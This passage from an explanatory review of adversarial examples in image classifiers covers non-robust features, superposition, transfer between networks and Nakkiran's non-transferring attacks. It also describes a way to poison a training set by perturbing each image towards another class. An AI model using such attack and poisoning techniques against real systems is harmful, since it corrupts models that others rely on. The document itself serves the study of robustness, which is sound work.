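where tr adds up the diagonal entries and d is the number of measurements. (The proof drops the factor ½ from the log-likelihood, so the formula strictly gives twice the rise in ℓ. Nothing else depends on this.)

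In the example, C must exceed 400. With C = 800, x₁ contributes (1 + 1/799)², or about 1, and x₂ contributes (1 + 1/1)² = 4, so the added loss is about 3.0. If the same total variance were split equally between the two measurements, the added loss would be only 0.01. The theorem proves that, for any fixed total variance, the attacker does the least damage when every direction has equal variance, which makes the two distances proportional.

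Ilyas and colleagues slightly overstate the connection when they write that such a mismatch corresponds precisely to the existence of non-robust features, because the class means don't appear in the formula. If x₂ had the same small variance and no relation to the label, the added loss would still be 3.0. The attack also raises the likelihood loss without necessarily causing errors, since about half the time it pushes x₂ further onto the correct side. The fragile direction matters for classification because of the weight Σ⁻¹μ, which is large only if a measurement has small variance and also differs between the classes.

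### What adversarial training learns in this model

Theorem 2 describes the learner that fits the same model to attacked data. It still learns the true mean, but it learns a different covariance:

Σᵣ = ½ Σ* + (1/λ)·I + √( (1/λ)·Σ* + ¼ Σ*² ).

Here 1/λ is zero when there is no attacker and rises with the attacker's budget. The extra terms matter much more for a measurement that hardly varies than for one that already varies a lot, so the learner in effect treats the consistent measurement as if it were noisy.

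With 1/λ = 0.1, a value chosen for illustration and not calculated from a budget, the learned variance of x₁ rises from 1 to 1.19, and that of x₂ rises almost fifty-fold, from 0.0025 to 0.117. The two weights become nearly equal, at 0.84 and 0.85. The third row of the table uses the 1/λ that follows from the theorem's constraint when the attacker's root-mean-square shift is 0.2, and the last row gives the linear classifier with the highest accuracy under attack.

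| Classifier | Weight on x₂ for each unit on x₁ | Unaltered inputs | Under L2 attack, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40 | 98.7% | 9% |
| Theorem 2, 1/λ = 0.1 | 1.02 | 86% | 79% |
| Theorem 2, 1/λ = 0.048 | 1.8 | 88% | 78% |
| Most accurate under attack | 0.57 | 85% | 80% |

Training on the likelihood under attack therefore gets close to the best achievable accuracy under attack, though it aims at something slightly different.

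To get an exact answer, Ilyas and colleagues change the attacker's problem. The attacker chooses a single matrix M and shifts every input x by M(x − μ), with an average squared length of ε², instead of picking a separate shift of length ε for each input. The best choice is M = (λΣ − I)⁻¹. By Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation, the slope of the worst-case loss equals the slope of the ordinary loss at the worst attack. Adversarial training, which is gradient descent on attacked examples, therefore leads to the robust solution. Setting the slope to zero gives Σᵣ = (I + M)²Σ*, and solving for Σᵣ gives the formula above. The new problem matches the original only as the number of measurements goes to infinity, and the theorem of Ilyas and colleagues covers only sufficiently small ε, so a two-feature example illustrates the formula but is not a case where it is exact.

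Tsipras and colleagues had observed that the input gradients of adversarially trained networks look more meaningful to people. In the Gaussian model, the classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ. Theorem 3 shows that the largest possible angle between this gradient and the line joining the two class means, over all choices of the mean, is smaller after adversarial training. In the example, the angle falls from 83° to 40°. The standard classifier's gradient points almost entirely along the faint cue, although the classes differ mostly in x₁.

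### When robustness costs accuracy

The standard classifier in the table is more accurate on unaltered inputs than any of the robust ones, because they make little use of the information in x₂. Ilyas and colleagues point out that this trade-off is not inevitable, because some distributions allow a classifier to be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

A variation on the two-feature example shows how that can happen. Suppose x₁ always lies within 0.5 of y, and x₂ always lies within 0.02 of 0.1y, with every value in these ranges equally likely. Either feature alone now identifies the class without error. A least-squares fit still gives x₂ more than sixty times the weight of x₁, because x₂ is more consistent. The fit classifies every unaltered input correctly but gets every input wrong under an attack with ε = 0.2. A classifier that uses only x₁ is right on every input, even under attack,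 because the attacker can't move x₁ across zero.

Useful non-robust features create a trade-off between accuracy and robustness only when they carry information about the label that the robust features lack. When the robust features suffice to predict the label, a standard learner may still use the non-robust ones, but a robust learner loses no accuracy by ignoring them.

Here too, the result depends on the learner. A maximum-margin classifier, which puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, would rely mainly on x₁ and withstand the attack. Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, see this as a general problem for theories built on linear models. On some Gaussian data, standard and adversarial training converge to the same maximum-margin classifier, so such a theory doesn't explain why real networks are fragile.

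### Goh's two constructed features

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for features of this kind in real images by restricting himself to linear ones. A linear feature is a weighted sum aᵀx of pixel values, divided by its standard deviation s so that its variance is 1. Its correlation with the label under the worst L2 attack is then

E[ y·f(x) ] − ε·‖a‖₂ / s.

The first term is the feature's usefulness and the second is the attacker's gain, which is large when the data vary little along a. For x₂ in the example, this gives 0.89 − 0.2/0.112, or −0.89, as found earlier.

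Goh applied the formula to separating trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. As features he used the singular vectors of the data, which are patterns ordered by how much the images vary along them. The patterns with fine detail were less robust, as expected, but also less useful, and no single pattern was both useful and non-robust. He then combined patterns in two ways to make features that were both.

One construction adds up many fragile patterns that each weakly predict the label. Suppose 400 independent measurements each have mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1, where the label y is +1 or −1. A single measurement has the right sign only 54% of the time. Their sum has mean 40y and standard deviation 20, so its sign is right about 98% of the time. An attacker who shifts every measurement by 0.2, a fifth of its standard deviation, can move the sum's mean from +40 to −40. Goh regards this construction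 as the closest to what Ilyas and colleagues have in mind. It also resembles the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, except that the many small weights here reflect real evidence about the label.

The other construction is the mixture that the formal definition lets through, a robust useful feature combined with a fragile useless one. Take x₁ and add 20 times a new measurement, x₃, which has mean zero in both classes and standard deviation 0.05. The mixture has a correlation of 0.58 with the label, all of it due to x₁, and an L2 attack with ε = 0.2 takes this to about −1.7. (The value can fall below −1 because the attack moves the feature outside its usual range.)

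Goh concludes that finding a succinct definition that separates the two constructions remains an open problem. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agree, but argue that D_det, the dataset with labels changed by a fixed rule, separates the two in practice. Attacks on the mixture would flip only x₃, so a new model trained on D_det would learn to associate x₁ with the opposite label and do badly on real data, unlike the networks in their experiment.

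### Why a model can learn from perturbations

For a linear classifier, a short calculation shows how a dataset of apparently mislabelled inputs can teach the right rule. Let the attacked classifier have weights w. The strongest L2 attack towards a target label t adds ε·t·w/‖w‖ to the input. If t is random, as in D_rand, the original input has no correlation with t, and the average of t·x over the new dataset is exactly

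ε·w/‖w‖.

The perturbations therefore reveal the weights of the classifier that the attacker used. A learner that takes these averages as its own weights recovers the original classifier, and in the two-feature example it classifies 98.7% of unaltered inputs correctly. With enough data, a smaller ε gives the same result, because ε affects only the scale. The learner would recover w even if w were useless, so its success on real data depends on how useful w was.

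D_det is harder to learn from because the original content now points away from the label. The average of t·x becomes −μ* + ε·w/‖w‖, or roughly (−1, 0.1) in the example. The averaging learner therefore gives x₁ the wrong sign and is right on only 16% of unaltered inputs. The least-squares learner of the previous section was right on 91% of them after training on the same data, because it divides each average by the variance and so gives more weight to x₂, which is small but very consistent. Learning from D_det therefore requires a learner that gives more weight to small, consistent features than to large, noisy ones. The 43.7% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues measured suggests that deep networks do this to a considerable extent.

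*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy on unaltered data even when it trains against an arbitrarily strong attacker, who moves the inputs so far that almost all of them look mislabelled. When the data has equal variance in every direction, this happens because an L2 attack lowers the score of every linear classifier with weights of a given length by the same amount, so it doesn't change which direction of the weights is best. The paper reports that this property doesn't carry over to CIFAR-10, and it presents the result as a warning against drawing conclusions about images from simple data.

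### How training selects features

In the Gaussian model, the learner fits a formula. Li and Li instead follow gradient descent through a small neural network and ask which features it picks up first. Their inputs consist of P patches, like an image cut into tiles. Each class j has a robust feature uⱼ and a non-robust feature vⱼ, which are directions of unit length at right angles to each other and to the features of every other class. Every patch of an input with label y contains one of that class's two features and some noise:

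x_p = α·u_y + noise in a robust patch,
x_p = β·v_y + noise in a non-robust patch.

The model rests on two assumptions about the data. The first is that a robust feature u_y, where it appears, is much stronger than a non-robust feature v_y, so its strength α is far larger than the non-robust strength β. The second is that non-robust features are spread over so many more patches that the sum of β³ over non-robust patches is far larger than the sum of α³ over robust ones. (The exponent may be higher than 3.) In a picture of a cat, for example, the ears are obvious but fill only a few patches, while a faint texture runs through the rest. The attacker's L∞ budget is about the size of β, which is enough to erase v_y from a patch and write in another class's feature, but far too small to remove u_y.

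The network has two layers, and its activation function is cubic for small inputs and linear for larger ones. Early in training, a filter for class i has weights of roughly A·uᵢ + B·vᵢ, where A and B start small and grow according to

A ← A + (step size)·A²·Σα³,
B ← B + (step size)·B²·Σβ³.

Each coefficient grows faster as it gets larger, so an early lead widens. B grows rapidly first because its sum is larger. By the time B is large, the network classifies the training data correctly, the loss is almost flat, and A remains near its starting value. Li and Li prove that, as the dimension grows, this network's error on unaltered test data tends to zero and its error under attack tends to 100%. The attack replaces v_y with another class's non-robust feature in each non-robust patch, which requires no knowledge of the trained weights.

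Adversarial training begins the same way, but once B is large enough, the attacks during training cancel the non-robust features in the training examples, and B stops growing. The attacker can't cancel the robust features, so A keeps growing until it dominates. The resulting network withstands almost every attack within the budget and is almost perfectly accurate on unaltered data. This is another theoretical setting without a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, since the robust features alone identify the class.

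In a simulation with two classes, Li and Li used one robust patch with α = 2, fifteen non-robust patches with β = 1, and a perturbation budget of 1.2. The sum of cubes is 8 for the robust features and 15 for the non-robust ones. Standard training mostly learned the non-robust features. Adversarial training first reached perfect accuracy on unaltered data with zero accuracy under attack, and robust accuracy began to rise only at about the 150th pass through the data. The outcome depends on the balance between the two kinds of feature. With seven non-robust patches instead of fifteen, their sum would be 7, and the inequality behind the theorem would reverse.

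They looked for the same pattern in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Following the method of Ilyas and colleagues, they rebuilt images to match the activations of a standard or an adversarially trained network, then tested a new network on both sets as it trained. With standard training, the new network did better on the images meant to hold non-robust features, and adversarial training shifted the balance towards the robust ones. This agrees with the theory, but the measurement depends on how well the rebuilt images separate the two kinds of features, and Crawford and colleagues found signs that robustified images still contain non-robust features.

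Li and Li's proof covers two-layer networks and an attack of one gradient step, and they leave deeper networks and multi-step attacks such as PGD to future work. Their larger assumption is that the data contain strong, rare robust features and weak, common non-robust ones. The theorem shows what gradient descent does under that assumption, but experiments are needed to test whether it holds for photographs.

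### How interfering features help an attacker

The models so far give every feature its own direction. Superposition is what happens when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. It can get away with this if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present in any one input. But k directions in a space of n < k dimensions can't all be at right angles, so when feature i is present with strength aᵢ, the network also registers a false trace of feature j, with strength

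aᵢ·⟨fᵢ, fⱼ⟩,

where the brackets denote the overlap (the dot product) of the two directions. Researchers call this interference. On ordinary inputs only a few traces add up, and the network can learn a negative bias that suppresses them. An attacker can make all of them add up at once.

Suppose a target feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 others, and the attacker may change every feature by at most 0.05. The attacker could change the target's reading by only 0.05 without the overlaps, but the 100 small changes add another 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, for a total of 0.55. The effect is weaker for an L2 budget but doesn't disappear. If the network spreads k unit-length directions evenly over n dimensions, and we ignore the bias, the largest change in any one reading grows by a factor of √(k/n). For 100 features in 20 dimensions, this is about 2.2.

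In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found that small networks' vulnerability to adversarial examples rose and fell with the number of features per dimension, a measure of superposition. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, and noted compelling theories that don't involve it. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) studies this link further with synthetic toy models and public datasets.

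In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) study a toy network that compresses 100 input features into 20 hidden units and must then reconstruct all 100. They measure superposition by adding up the squared lengths of the 100 feature directions and dividing by the number of hidden units. A value above 1 means that the network represents more features than it has hidden units. They attack the network with one gradient step, under an L2 budget of 10% of the average input's length, to make the reconstruction as bad as possible.

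To vary the amount of superposition, 30 networks were trained on data that ranged from having every feature present to having only a tenth of them present at a time. Sparser data led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attack. With the attack from *Toy Models of Superposition*, the correlation between superposition and vulnerability was about 0.99. With the gradient attack, there was a dip where the networks arranged features in pairs of opposite directions.

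Gorton and Lewis recognise that this comparison changes the data along with the network, but they argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make the networks less vulnerable. They also ran the experiment in the other direction, by training toy networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these adversarially trained networks had less superposition than standard ones. In the pair they examined closely, the standard network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. The adversarially trained networks also tended to be more robust than their level of superposition would predict, which suggests that the pattern of overlaps matters as well as the amount.

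For real images, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18 networks, a common design for classifying photographs, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. No one can count the true features of such a network, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a small number of learned features, and it should be less accurate when more features overlap. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in the last group of layers from 126 to 351, while a one-step attack raised it only to 128.

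Both results fit superposition, but they are also roughly what the non-robust features account predicts. A network that has stopped using thousands of fragile patterns has fewer features to store and should be easier to rebuild. An attack that adds many faint patterns of the target class should increase the number of active features. Gorton and Lewis could not directly change the superposition of a real network, so they couldn't test whether doing so would affect its robustness. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause and leave open whether it is the main one.

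### A toy network that dropped its non-robust features

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarially trained networks have less superposition because the training makes them abandon non-robust features, leaving fewer features to store. He used the same toy network of 100 features and 20 hidden units, and counted a feature as dropped when the length of its direction fell below 0.01. With ordinary features, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than standard networks did at all four sparsity levels he tested.

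He then built data with two known kinds of feature. He multiplied 30 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. The adversarially trained network dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the standard network dropped none at the two highest levels.

The match is striking, but the design makes it likely. Elimadi's non-robust features are simply small ones. The task is to reconstruct the input, so there is no label for them to predict, and "useful" can't mean what it did for Ilyas and colleagues. A feature thirty times smaller than another contributes about 900 times less to the squared error, so dropping it adds very little error. Under the paper's rule for setting the budget, the attack would be roughly five to seven times as large as the largest value a non-robust feature can take, so keeping such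 a feature could hardly help against it. Elimadi, an independent researcher, acknowledges that his version of the distinction is an approximation and that the next step is to test real networks.

The experiment shows that adversarial training can reduce superposition by removing features, without rearranging the remaining ones to overlap less. If the same happens in ResNet18, the lower superposition of robust networks would be a result of giving up non-robust features, not the source of their robustness.

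### Rival or complement

Adversarial examples can exist without superposition. The Gaussian model has no overlapping features, and Li and Li assume enough dimensions for every feature to have a direction at right angles to all the others. Standard training still produces a fragile classifier in both models. But overlap also seems able to cause vulnerability without a special class of fragile features. In Gorton and Lewis's main experiment, all 100 features had the same scale and importance, and the networks still became more vulnerable as they packed more of these features together.

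The two accounts differ on what a perturbation contains. Under the non-robust features account, it contains faint evidence for the target class. If interference were the only cause, it would contain small amounts of many features that are unrelated to the target and only happen to overlap with it inside one network. This closely resembles Goh's second construction, in which a single measurement combines a useful signal with irrelevant material that the attacker can change. The D_det result counts against both because a new network would learn to associate the irrelevant features with the target label, which would not help it classify real images of that class.

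Gorton and Lewis say in one line of a table that training on perturbations works because they combine "genuinely useful circuits". But a circuit that is useful for recognising wheels can be useless for recognising frogs. Their explanation would be stronger if separately trained networks developed similar overlaps between features, so that the new network responded to the perturbation as the old one had. They would still have to explain why the new network recognises unaltered images of frogs, in which features such as wheels are absent.

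Superposition is therefore a weak replacement for the non-robust features account, at least for the PGD examples used in the retraining experiments, but a more convincing addition to it. Non-robust features are patterns in the data, and Ilyas and colleagues say little about how a network stores them. If a network stores thousands of faint patterns in a limited space, the patterns will overlap, and an attacker can then affect several of them with each small change. Researchers will not know how much of an attack's success comes from the overlaps and how much from the patterns themselves until they can alter the superposition in a real image network while keeping its features.

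## Transfer between networks, and adversarial examples that do not transfer

If an attack alters patterns that are really in the data, its adversarial examples should also fool other networks that have learned those patterns, whereas examples that exploit a quirk of one trained network should fool only that network. Transfer is therefore one of the few ways to tell non-robust features from adversarial bugs, and experiments on image networks have found both.

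### Why shared features lead to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues expect adversarial examples to transfer between separately trained networks because the networks should learn similar non-robust features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017) had already found that the directions in which different models are vulnerable overlap considerably, and Ilyas and colleagues suggest that these shared directions are non-robust features.

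The prediction applies only to models that learn similar features. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* also describes a task on which adversarial examples don't transfer between linear and quadratic models. Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples hardly transfer between networks trained with different kinds of learning objective.

Adding a third measurement to the two-feature example shows why transfer is usually partial. This measurement, x₃, hardly varies and is unrelated to the label. By an accident of training, classifier A gives it a weight of 60, while classifier B gives it no weight. Both have the usual weights of 1 on x₁ and 40 on x₂. An L2 attack on A with ε = 0.2 changes each measurement in proportion to A's weight on it, so it moves x₃ by 0.17 and x₂ by 0.11. This fools A almost every time, but it fools B only about 40% of the time, because B responds only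 to the changes in the features x₂ and, very slightly, x₁. The change in x₃ does not transfer because it exploits a bug in A.

### The test with five architectures

To test the prediction, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on D_det, the dataset of adversarial examples they had made with a ResNet-50 and labelled by a fixed rule. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the ResNet-50 fooled ordinarily trained networks of each architecture. The architectures that reached higher accuracy on real test images after training on D_det were also fooled more often. At Preetum Nakkiran's suggestion, they repeated the comparison with targeted attacks, counting a success only when the second network predicted the attacker's chosen class, and the relationship held.

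With only five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to pass the usual 5% significance test, and one unusual architecture can change it a lot. The correlation could also arise because architectures that respond strongly to any faint pattern both learn more from small perturbations and make more errors on perturbed inputs. The targeted version makes this explanation less likely, since general sensitivity wouldn't lead a network to one particular wrong class. The test supports a link between learning from perturbations and being fooled by them, but it doesn't measure how much transfer comes from shared features.

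An experiment that changes which features networks share is more informative. In *DVERGE*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained groups of small networks on CIFAR-10 to have different weaknesses. After ordinary training, they altered images within a small L∞ limit until one network's hidden activations resembled those for a different image, then trained the other networks to give the altered images their original labels. Afterwards, attacks hardly transferred within the group, and accuracy on unaltered images had fallen only slightly.

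Part of this follows from the method, since each network in effect trains on adversarial examples made for the others. It is more interesting that the networks kept their accuracy. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy because it discourages all non-robust features, whereas Yang and colleagues let each network keep some, provided that the others used different ones. Their result suggests that CIFAR-10 contains enough non-robust features for each network to rely on a different set. But some of the remaining weaknesses could also be adversarial bugs, which wouldn't transfer either.

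### Why robust networks make better sources

Some studies have found that adversarial examples transfer better when they are made on adversarially trained networks. This seems hard for the account to explain, because these networks use fewer non-robust features, so examples made on them should transfer poorly if transfer comes from such features. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that examples made on a robust network fooled standard networks of other architectures more effectively than examples made on a standard network, although the advantage declined when the source network was very robust. *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) found that attacks on slightly robust networks carried over more of the internal features to other networks. It suggests that attacks on standard networks depend more on a few very vulnerable features that other networks may lack.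 *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also found that adversarially trained networks were better sources, and attributes this to their use of features that correspond to visible objects.

In the extended example, transfer also rises and then falls as adversarial training gets stronger. Suppose mild adversarial training removes A's useless weight on x₃ and leaves its other weights unchanged. The same attack on A then changes almost only x₂ and fools B 91% of the time, up from 40%. Stronger training might reduce the weights on x₁ and x₂ to 1 and 0.57, the most robust combination. The attack then mostly changes x₁, which has little effect on B, and fools B only 35% of the time.

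These findings can therefore fit the account, particularly since whether a feature counts as non-robust depends on how large a change is allowed. A network trained to withstand small changes may still use features that a larger change can reverse. But the findings count against the simple version of the argument, in which any two standard networks learn much the same fragile features. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared the adversarial sensitivity of different classifiers and found almost no similarity between standard ones, but consistent similarity between adversarially trained ones. Ordinary PGD examples transferred weakly except within the adversarially trained group, where they did about as well as an attack designed to transfer.

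### Nakkiran's examples that do not transfer

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the clearest evidence for adversarial bugs. Nakkiran suspected that PGD adds features of the target class to an image because it follows the gradient towards that class. For example, when PGD pushes a picture of a dog towards "plane", it may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. He wanted adversarial examples without these features.

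He trained a ResNet18 f on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more, f₁ to f₁₀, from different random starting weights. For an image x with true label y and target t, the attack then minimises

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y).

The first term pushes f towards the target class, as PGD does. The second keeps the other ten networks' predictions correct. In the extended example, the second term penalises changing x₂, which would also mislead the other classifiers, but it doesn't penalise changing x₃. If the attacker puts the whole budget of 0.2 into x₃, A's average score in the direction of the label falls from 5 to −7, while B's doesn't change.

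Nakkiran tested the resulting examples on a newly trained ResNet18 that was not used to make them. He also repeated the D_det experiment and tested the retrained network on both the true and the shifted labels. He used budgets of 8/255 for L∞ and 2.5 for L2. The L2 budget was five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used.

| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Accuracy after retraining, true labels | Accuracy after retraining, shifted labels |
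|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attack fooled the original network almost as often as PGD did, but its examples hardly ever transferred. A new network trained on them learned almost nothing about the true classes. It learned the visible content instead and associated dogs with the label "frog", so its accuracy on the true labels was well below the 10% expected from guessing.

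The second term of the loss may have contributed to this. It rewards changes that make the other networks more confident of the true class, so the perturbation could add features of that class, which would reinforce the misleading rule. Random target labels avoid the problem because features of the true class then carry almost no information about the recorded label. When Crawford and colleagues trained on non-transferring examples, accuracy was 7.8% with the fixed rule and 11.3% with random labels. Ordinary PGD examples gave 33.4% and 62.0%. The 11.3% is close to guessing, so the non-transferring perturbations seem to contain very little information about the target class.

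Ordinary PGD examples, by contrast, contain enough non-robust features to poison a training set. Nakkiran points out that renaming the labels in D_det gives a way to do this. An attacker perturbs every training image slightly towards the next class and leaves the correct labels in place. Based on the figures from Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on those images would give unaltered test images a predictable wrong label 43.7% of the time.

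### Fragile classifiers without fragile patterns

Nakkiran also built a dataset called adversarial squares to show that a network can be vulnerable even when the data contain no non-robust features. Each image is entirely black or entirely white, with pixel values of −1 or +1, and the task is to classify it by color. He added random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A linear classifier can distinguish black from white even if an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9.

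He then trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it matched 99.9% of the training labels. A change of only 0.01 per pixel flipped its output on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data, when it had learned the right boundary. But to fit the roughly 1,000 wrong labels, it had to classify particular white images as "black" when the images around them were also white. It could tell these images apart only by their pixel noise, so its output had to change sharply over very short distances. The effect requires both the wrong labels and the pixel noise.

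Whether these data have no non-robust features depends on the definition. Nakkiran considers the definition from Ilyas and colleagues vacuous, so he doesn't use it. For any robust feature f, one can define a second feature that equals f on every image the distribution can produce and −f on every other image. The second feature predicts the label just as well, but a tiny change that pushes one pixel outside the normal noise range flips its sign. Every dataset with a robust feature therefore has a non-robust one too. By the same definition, the output of the fragile ResNet18 would count as a useful non-robust feature. This is a good objection to the formal definition and another reason to judge the account by its experiments.

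Engstrom and colleagues accept both constructions, since they claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They reply that this is enough to ensure that adversarial examples "will not just go away as we fix bugs in our models". They add that networks trained on the squares are not vulnerable when there is no label noise or overfitting, which they see as further evidence that the dataset matters. The dataset does matter, but wrong labels are a fault in the training sample rather than a pattern that helps to classify new images, so the squares support Nakkiran's point at least as well.

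They also report that Nakkiran's non-transferring examples fall on the trend line from the test with five architectures. These examples transfer very little, and networks trained on them learn very little. This strengthens the link between transfer and learning, but it is not fully independent evidence, because both measures depend on whether a second network responds to the perturbation as the first one did.

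Their reply is less convincing on how much more networks rely on the perturbations than on the visible content. They cite their own D_det network, which did better on the true labels than on the shifted ones. In Nakkiran's L∞ experiment with ordinary PGD, the network scored 23.7% on the true labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones. It still learned something from the perturbations, but the visible content had more influence.

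### Counting bugs with retrained copies

Nakkiran used a special attack to show that bugs exist. Crawford and colleagues asked how often ordinary PGD finds them. For each network they attacked, they trained four copies with the same architecture, data and procedure but different random starting weights, and averaged the copies' outputs. They assume that the copies learn the same features of the data but don't share each other's bugs. On this assumption, an adversarial example that changes the average output has altered features of the data, and one that leaves it unchanged has exploited a bug.

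Their measure, JS_Δ, uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of class probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge:

JS_Δ = JS( f̄(x), f̄(x_adv) ) / D.

Here f̄ is the average output of the copies, x is the original image and x_adv is its adversarial version. D is the average distance between the outputs for two unaltered images, one from the original class and one from the class the attack produced. If an attack turns "dog" into "frog", a value of 1 means that the copies' average output changed as much as it typically differs between real images of a dog and a frog. A value near 0 indicates a bug.

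They attacked a standard ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted L∞ PGD and calculated JS_Δ for the examples that succeeded.

| | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under attack | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Successful examples with JS_Δ below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |
| Successful examples with JS_Δ below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
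| Successful examples with JS_Δ below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

Most successful examples scored below 0.10 at the smallest budget, but almost none did at 8/255. Crawford and colleagues conclude that bugs often need smaller perturbations than non-robust features do, and that gradient attacks tend to use the features once the budget is large enough to alter them. The pattern was similar on SVHN, the dataset of house numbers, but the change came at larger budgets, and 10.3% of examples still scored below 0.10 at 8/255.

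To check that low scores pick out a different kind of example, they tested whether examples survived the random changes that the network had seen in training (flips, crops, small rotations and shifts in colour). Training with such changes encourages a network to use features that survive them, so an attack on real features should survive them too. They made one set of examples with ordinary PGD and a non-transferring set with Nakkiran's method, both with a budget of 16/255. After the random changes, 95.1% of the ordinary examples kept the attacker's label and 4.5% went back to the original one. Only 3.9% of the non-transferring examples kept the attacker's label, and 85.7% went back.

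This is good evidence that the two extremes differ, but the examples in between are harder to classify. Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range, and the share of bugs at 1/255 varies from 23% to 64% depending on the cut-off. Small budgets may also lower the score because, when an image lies very close to the attacked network's boundary, a slight change to a genuine feature can push the image across while hardly affecting the copies. The measure then counts a feature as a bug.

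The measure can also err in the other direction. The copies share an architecture and a training set, so any quirk that this combination produces every time will look like a feature of the data. A score above 0.10 also doesn't mean the example fools the copies. At the same budget of 8/255, only 52.1% of Nakkiran's PGD examples transferred with their target label, although his networks and attack settings were somewhat different. Many of the examples that Crawford and colleagues attribute to features probably involve both features and quirks, like the attack on classifier A.

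### What sharpness-aware minimisation removes

Crawford and colleagues also looked at how the loss changes when an adversarial image is moved slightly in random directions. In the cases they plotted, the loss for the attacker's label rose steeply around a bug but gently around a feature-based example, as it did around an ordinary image. This suggested that discouraging sharp changes in the loss during training might remove bugs in particular.

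Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is such a method. Adversarial training perturbs the inputs, whereas SAM perturbs the network's weights and leaves the inputs alone:

minimise over θ: E[ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(θ + v, x, y) ].

Sharpness-aware minimization was originally meant to improve accuracy on unaltered data. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, found that it also gives some robustness. In one comparison, it raised accuracy under AutoAttack, with an L2 budget of 32/255, from 3.4% to 25.4%, and accuracy on unaltered images from 76.0% to 78.7%. Adversarial training in the L2 norm reached 57.5% under the same attack, but only 64.2% on unaltered images.

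Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to more robust features. They analyse a linear classifier with one robust measurement and many weak ones, each with mean ηy, and calculate the ratio of the weight on the robust measurement to the total weight on the weak ones. Adversarial training with budget ε multiplies this ratio by η/(η − ε). SAM with a small weight perturbation of size ε multiplies it by about 1 + ⅔ε². With η = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, adversarial training doubles the ratio, but SAM increases it by only 0.7%. The two perturbations are in different units, and Zhang and colleagues say SAM needs a much larger one to match adversarial training. Still, an effect this small is a weak explanation for a 22-point gain in robustness.

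Crawford and colleagues offer a different explanation. On CIFAR-10, SAM reduced the share of successful examples with JS_Δ below 0.10 from 64.3% to 27.8% at a budget of 1/255, and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN at 3/255, the share fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, but did not improve at 5/255.

They then measured how large a change it takes to alter the features themselves, and found that SAM had made bugs rarer but had not made the features less fragile. They searched for the smallest change that would fool a network, using gradients from its copies so that the change would depend on shared features and not on the network's own bugs. On CIFAR-10, the average L∞ change was 0.013 (about 3/255) for both the standard and SAM networks, and 0.051 (about 13/255) for an adversarially trained network.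 The average L2 change was 0.38 for the first two and 1.61 for the third.

This would also explain why SAM doesn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, since a network's bugs don't contribute to that accuracy. The L2 budget that Zhang and colleagues used, 32/255 or about 0.13, fits this explanation too, because it is a third of the average change needed to alter features in the CIFAR-10 networks of Crawford and colleagues. Their evidence favours the view that SAM helps by removing bugs rather than by making features more robust, provided that the copies share the features that matter.

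### Which cause matters at which budget

The shares in the table describe only successful attacks, and attacks succeed much less often at small budgets. Multiplying each share by the accuracy lost roughly estimates the damage from each cause. Crawford and colleagues' standard CIFAR-10 network classified 94.1% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 1/255 it lost about 28 percentage points, around 18 of them to bugs (JS_Δ below 0.10) and 10 to features. At 3/255 it lost 90 points, around 36 to bugs and 55 to features. Features accounted for about 80 of the 93 points lost at 5/255, and for nearly all of those lost at 8/255.

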